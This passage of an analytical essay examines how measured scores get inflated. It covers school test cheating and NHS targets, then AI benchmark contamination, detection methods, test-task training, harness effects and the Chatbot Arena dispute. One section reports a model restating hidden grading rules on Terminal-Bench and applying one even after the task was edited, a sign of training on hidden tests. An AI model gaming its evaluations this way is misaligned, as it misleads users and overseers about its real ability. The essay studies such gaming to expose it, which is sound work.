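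This result depends on several assumptions. First, users must value the untested work enough. In this example, the bonus lowers the value to users only if they value untested work more than twice as much as tested work. If they valued both equally, the total would rise from 1.33 to 2. Second, the two efforts must compete. If the last term of the cost had a minus sign, each sort of work would make the other easier. Both efforts would then start at 2, and the bonus would raise tested work to 3.33 and untested work to 2.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same distinction for teachers and conclude that rewarding basic skills is more attractive where teaching them makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking. The example also assumes that nobody can reward e₂ directly and that the developer does some of it without a bonus.

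It is unclear whether AI developers' work on abilities that benchmarks test competes with work on abilities they don't. Desai and colleagues found that models rank similarly on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which may mean that progress on one helps the other, or only that larger models are better at both. Even a broad improvement takes staff time that could have gone into something else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that, in general, the reward for one task should be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though such clauses are common in commercial construction. A commercial buyer can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get a rushed job. This explanation is plausible, but it fits a pattern people had already noticed, and Holmstrom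 and Milgrom also mention another explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway.

### School tests in Chicago, Texas and Kentucky

American schools offer a better test of the theory because researchers can often compare results on a rewarded exam with results on one with lower stakes. They have also measured outright cheating.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 and looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and hardly grew the next. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. In most classrooms the two signs were largely unrelated. But among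 classrooms with the strangest answer patterns, the share with suspicious jumps rose steeply, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

They checked this method in spring 2002, when the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the official exam. The average Chicago class had gained 14.3 points in reading since the previous year. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points, but only 12.6 points of that gain remained at the retest. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and their gain at the retest was 21.1. Ranking these two groups by their gains on the official exam would therefore have put the group with the smaller retest gain first.

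Cheating also increased when the incentives grew stronger. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who did badly. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, these policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from a baseline of 1.1%. Classrooms equally far above average showed no significant change. The policies therefore increased cheating mainly in weaker classrooms, which does the most damage to a ranking because it inflates the scores that should be lowest.

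The estimate of 4% to 5% is probably low, because the method often misses moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases. Even so, this kind of cheating probably did not occur in most classrooms, and altered answer sheets seem unlikely to explain the large gains that whole states reported at the time.

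Texas reported some of the largest gains in test scores, and teachers' evaluations there depended partly on the state test. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared results on that test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that covers a sample of pupils and has no consequences for them or their teachers. They expressed gains in standard deviations so that the two tests could be compared. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national improvement. The state test results also suggested that black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils, but the NAEP reading results did not support this.

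Some of the improvement was real. Texas's fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP improved by 0.25 to 0.43, well ahead of the national trend, although the gains on the state test were larger. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised Texas's NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated the two papers as directly conflicting. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the two teams had asked different questions and used different data. The teams disagree mostly about how much Texas improved, and that disagreement doesn't explain why the gains on the state's own test were so much larger.

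In a starker case, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, as Education Week (2008) reported. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus". That word may be too strong for such gaps in general, because two reading tests can cover different skills, and a school that teaches what its state requires is doing its job. Klein and colleagues said more cautiously that the mismatch raised serious questions about what the gains meant.

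Texas and Kentucky became famous because their gaps were large. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives a better idea of the usual size, using more than 600 two-year trends from state tests between 2009 and 2024. On average, the state tests overstated progress relative to NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The Texas reading gap works out at nearly twice that for white pupils, and it was larger for pupils of colour. State and national trends were still considerably correlated, at an estimated 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the years and on how much error the state tests contain.

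NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so only about half the variation in its two-year trends reflects real differences between states. The rest is noise. The state tests cover nearly every pupil. When Reardon and colleagues corrected the state trends for their average bias and shrank them, as in the calculation above, the result was in some cases a better estimate of the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own figure. A measure that people have reason to inflate can therefore be more useful than a noisy one they have no reason to inflate, as long as there is a second test to correct it with.

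### Ambulances and waiting lists in England

English health targets produced a similar mixture of false numbers and real improvement. *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a 2006 article by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examines the government's requirement that ambulance services reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If staff had recorded the true times, the number of calls should have fallen fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. Some services instead reported a spike of calls just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

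Ambulance services could also improve their figures by changing how they classified calls. Bevan and Hood report that the share logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Some of this variation may come from honest differences in judgement, but it made comparisons between services nearly meaningless. It could also hurt patients, because some people in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been labelled life-threatening.

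The main counterevidence comes from waiting lists for planned hospital treatment. From about 2000, England published waiting-time targets and threatened the managers of hospitals that missed them, a policy that critics called "targets and terror". Scotland had a similar health service but no such policy. In 2008, Carol Propper and colleagues reported that long waits had become less common in England relative to Scotland. In a 2010 paper, they looked for the harm that the multitask model predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

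Comparing England with Scotland gives much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after figure, although the two countries differed in other ways and hospitals reported their own waiting times. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where an organisation has slack. In the multitask model, a hospital with idle operating theatres can treat patients sooner without doing less of its other work. Patients also want shorter waits for their own sake, whereas people want a high test score only as a sign of something else.

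### Conditions that decide the outcome

A rewarded measure stays most informative when improving what it measures is easier than faking the score. How easy it is to fake depends largely on who controls the measuring. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a cheating teacher would have had to handle two different exams. Jacob and Levitt thought that proper safeguards could greatly reduce such cheating at fairly low cost. English ambulance services recorded their own response times, and AI developers usually run the benchmarks in their launch announcements themselves. Having someone else do the measuring should help, although an auditor who depends on the developer for fees may not be much stricter.

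Sharp thresholds increase the incentive to game a measure. When a call answered in eight minutes counts as a success and one answered in nine as a failure, a small falsification brings a large reward. First place on a leaderboard is also a threshold, since a lead of half a point may bring most of the publicity. If buyers treated a half-point lead as a tie, developers would have less reason to manufacture such a lead.

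The developer in the multitask example did not cheat, so safeguards against cheating would not have helped. The options in such a case are to measure more of what users value or to attach less money to the part that is easy to measure. Which is better depends on facts about AI development that outsiders mostly don't know, such as how much staff time a popular benchmark takes away from other work.

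AI benchmark scores are easier to check than school exam scores. Anyone with access to a model can test it on new questions as often as they can afford to, and so estimate how much of its published score reflects real ability. In Chicago, retesting about a hundred classrooms once required the cooperation of the whole school system.

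## How do developers raise scores without raising ability?

The most direct way to raise a benchmark score is to train the model on the test questions. Developers can also train it on the test's format and subject without using the questions, or change the testing conditions without changing the model. Researchers agree that training on the questions is wrong. The other methods are less clearly gaming, because they can also make a model more useful.

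### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can happen by accident, because web crawls pick up test questions and copies of them in forum posts and code repositories. Developers may also add them to training data on purpose, as Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken*. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four forms of contamination: the exact question, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, and a discussion of the benchmark. These raise scores by different amounts. A model that has seen the source document may have learned the subject, but memorising an answer key doesn't help it outside the test.

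Developers usually look for leaks by searching their training data for long runs of words that also appear in a benchmark. This search would find a web page that copied the earlier pump question word for word, but would miss one that asks how long two taps need to fill a bath if one takes three hours and the other six. Training on paraphrases like this still raises scores, so finding no matches does not prove that the data contain no leaks.

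A search for similar meaning catches more. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, first for exact matches and near-copies, then for similar meaning. Comparing those five million or so pairs is manageable, but the same check on trillions of words of web text would take far more computation. The search also left out the tests' reference answers. Only someone with access to the training data can run these checks.

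Benchmark creators can put a canary string, a long random code, in each of their files so that developers can discard any file that contains it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) explains that a model that later reproduces the code must have memorised it, because nobody could guess it. The method fails when people copy the questions without the code.

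Another way to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen the benchmark's file has no reason to assign the published order a higher probability than any other. A tester can shuffle the questions 99 times and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each version. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking above all 99 shuffles. *Excess Separability* rates this among the most statistically careful methods, but the method misses questions that the model saw one at a time or reworded. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which companies often withhold.

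Testers who can only send questions to a model can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to reproduce it word for word. In the pump question, a model can calculate "2 hours", but it should not be able to supply "9 hours" unless it has seen the question before. Supplying it is not proof, however, because 9 is the sum of the two times, and a model familiar with such tests might guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all reconstructed hidden options much less often in newly written questions than in existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the older ones.

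Estimates of how much of a benchmark has leaked into training data depend heavily on the method, because different methods count different things as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) checked 513 MMLU questions. A text search flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, with an estimated score gain of 3 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the subject area. Guessing tests on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the same questions.

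### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a test

Testers can avoid searching for leaks by writing new questions as hard as the old ones and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models. The team threw out any problem for which a second person got a different answer.

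The comparison is valid only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues showed participants four old problems and one new one, and participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. The new test was therefore similar in difficulty and perhaps slightly easier.

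Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost some accuracy, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or none. Even the models with inflated scores had real ability. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems also tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, although this explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). The rest may come from training on similar problems or from noise.

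The leading models may have shown no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can score equally well on old and new questions even if it saw all the old ones in training, because having seen them no longer raises its score.

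### Leaks in the models of 2026

More recent evidence comes from base models, which are language models before their developers train them to follow instructions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out the next questions in the test file, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced one programming problem down to the misspelling "examble".

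Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
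| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. However, the last column shows a penalty, not an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The questions that did not leak make up 19.9% of the test, so ERNIE solved about 86% of them (17.2 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the unleaked questions are typical of the test, the leak added about five points to ERNIE's score, not the 74 that the penalty removed.

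That estimate may understate how much ERNIE gained, because the model could have memorised questions that it did not write out. The true effect lies between the two figures. The study is therefore strong evidence that the training data included test sets, but much weaker evidence of how many points they added.

Qin and colleagues also looked at models after further training. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that were not in its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, and each model had only one attempt per task. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions for a task that calls for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This could be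 general knowledge, since music textbooks give standard ranges. General knowledge is a harder explanation to defend for an earlier finding by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, whose work Qin and colleagues were replicating. Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model kept applying a hidden rule even after they had edited the task to contradict it.

A lower score on a changed test is weaker evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. It may have been overtrained on the original tasks, or the altered ones may be harder. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows how large such a drop can be without a leak. The best models solved all 80 of its problems in Python but at most 11% in five obscure programming languages. Most human programmers would also do badly in one of these, Whitespace, where only spaces,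 tabs and line breaks have meaning.

### Does contamination change the ranking?

Contamination distorts a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Xiao and Cheng tested whether it does by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. The gap in accuracy averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions, after adjusting for differences in difficulty, but there was no gap for models trained on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions.

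They then applied it to 47 public models on four benchmarks. The models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect larger changes, since one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K. A model trained on paraphrases would escape this check, but the rankings also changed little on newly written questions, with a correlation of 0.972.

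These models were openly released in about 2023 and 2024, and the result may not hold for later ones. Qin and colleagues found leaks of 96% of HumanEval for one model and 7% for another. Whether these uneven leaks distort the models' ranking depends on how many of the leaked questions each model could have solved anyway.

A developer that wants first place on a broad benchmark may need to contaminate much of it. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to beat 21 rivals. The median model would need 16 subjects if the leaderboard averages the scores, and 44.5 if it counts how often a model beats each of the others, because a huge lead in one subject then counts no more than a small one. A model already near the top would need fewer. The calculation assumes that training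 on a subject brings the largest possible gain in that subject.

### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". One way is to mix questions and answers into the general training text. Another is to try different mixtures of data and keep the one with the best benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

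Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU and GSM8K on 56 base models, and compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the amount of computing power at which models start to do better than guessing. α is how quickly accuracy rises after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

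They then gave every model the same extra training (fine-tuning), using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models improved a lot, while newer ones improved only a little. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

This suggests the newer models were ahead because they had already had such practice. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the copies and originals then received the same further training, the difference disappeared again.

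Another experiment changed only the format. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, the harness normally does not show the model a list of options. It checks which answer the model considers the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no lead in this format, but when the harness listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, they led by more than 11 points:

| Benchmark | Lead without listed options | Lead with listed options | Lead with listed options after equal fine-tuning |
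|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Removing the answer options from MMLU also cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

Equal fine-tuning also changed the comparison between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about as well as the computing power used to train them would predict. In a 2024 version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reported that the 56 models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, where one model moved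 by 21. These shifts are much larger than those Xiao and Cheng found for contamination. For models of that period, practice for the test seems to have distorted rankings more than leaked questions did, although the two studies used different models and methods.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the correction shrinks the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth of its size. Models that used more computing power still did better, and some of the newer ones had the further advantage of being small. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took about as much computing power to train but is almost nine times as large and costs much more to run. The study does not cover models released after 2024.

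### Is preparing for a test legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as malpractice. They compare it to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

A model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems has probably become better at school mathematics, which benefits customers who need that skill. The case for real learning is weaker with MMLU, where much of the gain disappeared when the answer options were removed. Few customers ask multiple-choice questions, and practice helps them only if the improvement carries over to the form in which they will use the skill.

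Equal fine-tuning corrects for unequal preparation but has drawbacks. The evaluator has to pay for the training and find enough suitable data, which may not exist for an unusual task or may belong to a competitor. The evaluator also needs permission to fine-tune the model, which rules out many commercial ones. The results show which model is best after the same preparation, which should matter to a company that will adapt a model to its own work. The ordinary score may be more useful to someone who will use the model as sold.

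### The conditions of the test

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the test is run. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a model trained on one prompt format may fail badly when the test uses another, and that even spacing can matter. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the limit on the length of replies from 256 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,000, because the standard setting cut some models off before they reached an answer. These problems can arise without any intent to mislead, and they have no perfect solution. But a developer that tries ten prompt formats on its own model and only one on a rival's will produce a misleading comparison.

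Extra attempts can add even more. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts. It would score about 83% on a benchmark that counts any success, even though most of its attempts fail. The gain is smaller when the attempts give similar results. A model that solves the same 30 problems out of 100 on every attempt scores 30% however often it tries.

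Tools and feedback also raise scores. In Sharma and Chopra's study, GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 problems in an obscure language called Befunge-98 when it had one attempt and the language's documentation. It solved nine when it could run its program, see the errors and try again, up to five times. Programmers work this way too, so the higher score may be closer to real use. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning often improves the result, but it takes users more time and money, which a chart of scores alone doesn't show.

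GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the harness. The benchmark consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Context management determines how much of its earlier work a model can still use during a long task.

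The news site The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), treated 62.7% as the model's real result and attributed the other 37 points to the software around it. The foundation itself treats the Standard score as the one to compare with other models. A rival with equally good context management might also have gained 37 points.

The other reading is that the Standard harness held the model back. Context management does not solve an environment by itself, because the model still has to work out what to do. A test without OpenAI's own features may also give too little information to customers who will use Astra with them. On this view, the 99.9% score reflects what the system can do, and the 62.7% score is lower because the harness was unsuitable.

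Both readings are defensible. The Standard score better shows whether Astra beats another model, while the Provider Adapter score better shows what OpenAI's full system can do. Testing rival models with context management designed for them would show how much of the gain is specific to Astra. The foundation published both scores and named the harnesses, so anyone who read its results could avoid being misled. But people may still repeat the 99.9% figure without the conditions, or compare it with another model's Standard score.

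### Fraud, tuning and honest error

Suppose a model scores 90% on a public benchmark and 82% on a fresh version of it. The eight-point gap could come from fraud, if an engineer secretly added the test questions to the training data; from ordinary competitive tuning, if the company bought thousands of practice problems in the same style; or from an honest error, if the company's data filter missed a web page that reworded the questions.

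Accidental and deliberate contamination differ in what the developer knew, what it did about the contamination and what it told the public. The evidence is in training data, filtering records and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see. Gordienko and colleagues note that secret training data make the extent of contamination hard to verify. Xiao and Cheng add that a determined developer can evade all the detection methods, and that later training can hide the traces. A search that finds no contamination therefore does not prove that there was none.

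Developers also have no shared rules for what counts as gaming a benchmark. Wohnig and colleagues, who are promoting their own testing platform, point out that AI tests have no proctors, identity checks or appeals. They argue that the field's current norms often allow what would count as cheating in a human exam. Developers may therefore disagree about whether choosing training data by benchmark score is good engineering or gaming.

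Developers that publish their models are easier to catch. Qin and colleagues could find the leaks in ERNIE because Baidu had released the base model, and a company that sells access only to a finished product avoids that test. Even ERNIE's output cannot show whether anyone added the questions deliberately. But the low figures for the DeepSeek and Hy3 models show that developers can keep most exact copies out of their training data, so a leak of 96% is hard to explain just by the presence of the questions on the web.

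A buyer who can test the model on new questions has little need to know the developer's motive, but an investor or regulator who wants to know whether the company lied would need to see its training records.

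## What did the dispute over Chatbot Arena show?

Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in May 2023, has no fixed questions and no answer key. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Many people thought this would be hard to game, since developers can't train a model on questions that haven't been asked yet. By 2025 the Arena was the best-known ranking of chatbots, and companies advertised their places on it. That spring a group of researchers accused its organisers, by then called LMArena, of letting a few large companies distort the ranking.

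### From votes to ratings

A simple share of battles won would favour a model that had met weak opponents. The Arena instead gives each model a rating, R, using the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players and teams in sports. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to 64%, and a 10-point lead raises it to 51.4%. The Arena's software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can rate two models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

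The best models have similar Arena scores. In an October 2026 table from the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, the leader has 1525 points, but only 13 points separate second place from tenth. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader in one set of Arena data by deleting two of its 57,477 votes. They had searched for the most influential votes, and the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, so a buyer would have lost little by choosing either.

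### The private models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, drew on records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once. Their stake is a good reason to check their conclusions, and anyone can recount the many figures that come from public leaderboard files.

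The number of private models is harder to check because the Arena left them out of its published data. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script that entered 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, the replies identified 27 models as Meta's, ten as Google's and seven as Amazon's. Meta's were there shortly before the company released Llama 4. A model's reply about its maker can be wrong, and two of Meta's 27 were identified from a single reply each. But LMArena did not dispute the count in its response, and it has confirmed that it helped Meta test Llama 4 before release.

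Testing unreleased models is ordinary product development, but Singh and colleagues object that a company could test many variants and publish only the one with the highest score.

### The best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants. Each rating is too high or too low by chance, and the company keeps the variant whose rating has the largest upward error. A single rating has only about a 2% chance of being two or more standard errors too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 27 will be. On average, the highest of 27 ratings exceeds the true value by 2.0 standard errors. Submitting 50 variants would raise that only to 2.25.

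ITHome's table allows a rough conversion into points, because it gives the leading model a margin of ±9 after 4,892 votes. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 4.6 points, or 5.9 points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would appear about 12 points too good, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 13. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is therefore about right for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

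Votes cast after the choice carry no such bias, so they dilute the error. If a variant had n votes when the company chose it and then receives m fresh ones, and the Arena counts them all together, then

remaining excess ≈ initial excess × n / (n + m)

A score that is 12 points too high after 3,000 votes is 6 points too high after another 3,000 and 1.5 points too high after another 20,000. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, describes the bias as negligible after even a short period of further testing because of this decline.

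Scores are most open to inflation on the day of release. LMArena says it used to announce a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose which variant to release. At that stage, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high, enough to lift the tenth model in ITHome's table to second place. Even if the excess disappeared within weeks, the developer could still feature the inflated score in its launch announcement.

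Singh and colleagues also tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. The 17-point gap is only about one standard error of the difference between two such ratings. But because the copies were identical, the gap had to be due to chance, and it still put one copy several places above the other.

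### Variants that differ in what voters like

Real variants differ in how much voters like them. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measurement has a standard error of 6. The variant with the highest measured rating will on average be about 32 points above the typical one. About 28 of those points reflect a real preference among voters, and the other 4 or so are measurement error that fresh votes would remove.

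Singh and colleagues' second pair of submissions was closer to this case. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, but the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably did differ in their appeal to voters.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much their private variants usually differ. Singh and colleagues' simulations do not show this, and their paper reports the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied, correctly, that such a result depends on how much variation the researchers assume. Those gains would require the measured ratings to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, and one pair of Cohere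 models is too little evidence for either figure.

LMArena also regards the real part of the gain as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true if voters prefer a variant for its accuracy. But a variant may also win because it is chattier or more flattering, which doesn't help a company that needs a model to process invoices.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of one of its models, Maverick, went straight to second place on the Arena. Users were puzzled because Maverick did not seem that good to them, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. They were using a different version from the one on the Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had optimised for conversation.

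Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren* notes that Meta had mentioned the separate version in the small print and that the Arena had no explicit rule against it. LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the replies, and added the publicly downloadable version to the Arena. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the downloadable version did much worse.

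This episode is the best evidence in the dispute that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model to please voters. It was not a controlled experiment, and the two versions may have differed in other ways. New votes would not have helped, because they would only have made the experimental version's score more precise while customers used the other version.

Yann LeCun said the results "were fudged a little bit" in an interview with the *Financial Times* in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to start his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview as an attack on Meta's management of AI, so he had reasons to be harsh. However, he was confirming Meta's earlier acknowledgment that it had used separate models. He went further by speaking of several benchmarks and saying the aim was "to give better results", as quoted in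 Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The scores of Meta's 27 private models are not public, so it is still unknown whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it scored best among them.

### Who received the data

When a company runs its model on its own servers for a battle, it sees the visitor's request. Singh and colleagues estimate from the battle counts that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

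LMArena answered that open models account for 40.9% of the data. This is higher than the share Singh and colleagues reported for fully open-source models, mostly because it also counts "open-weight" models such as Llama, which can be downloaded without their training data or code. Singh and colleagues put the share of 83 open-weight models at 29.7%, which brings their total for both kinds to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The inequality per model is also smaller than the headline shares suggest. If the remaining 119 models are the proprietary ones, each received about 0.5% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one.

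LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

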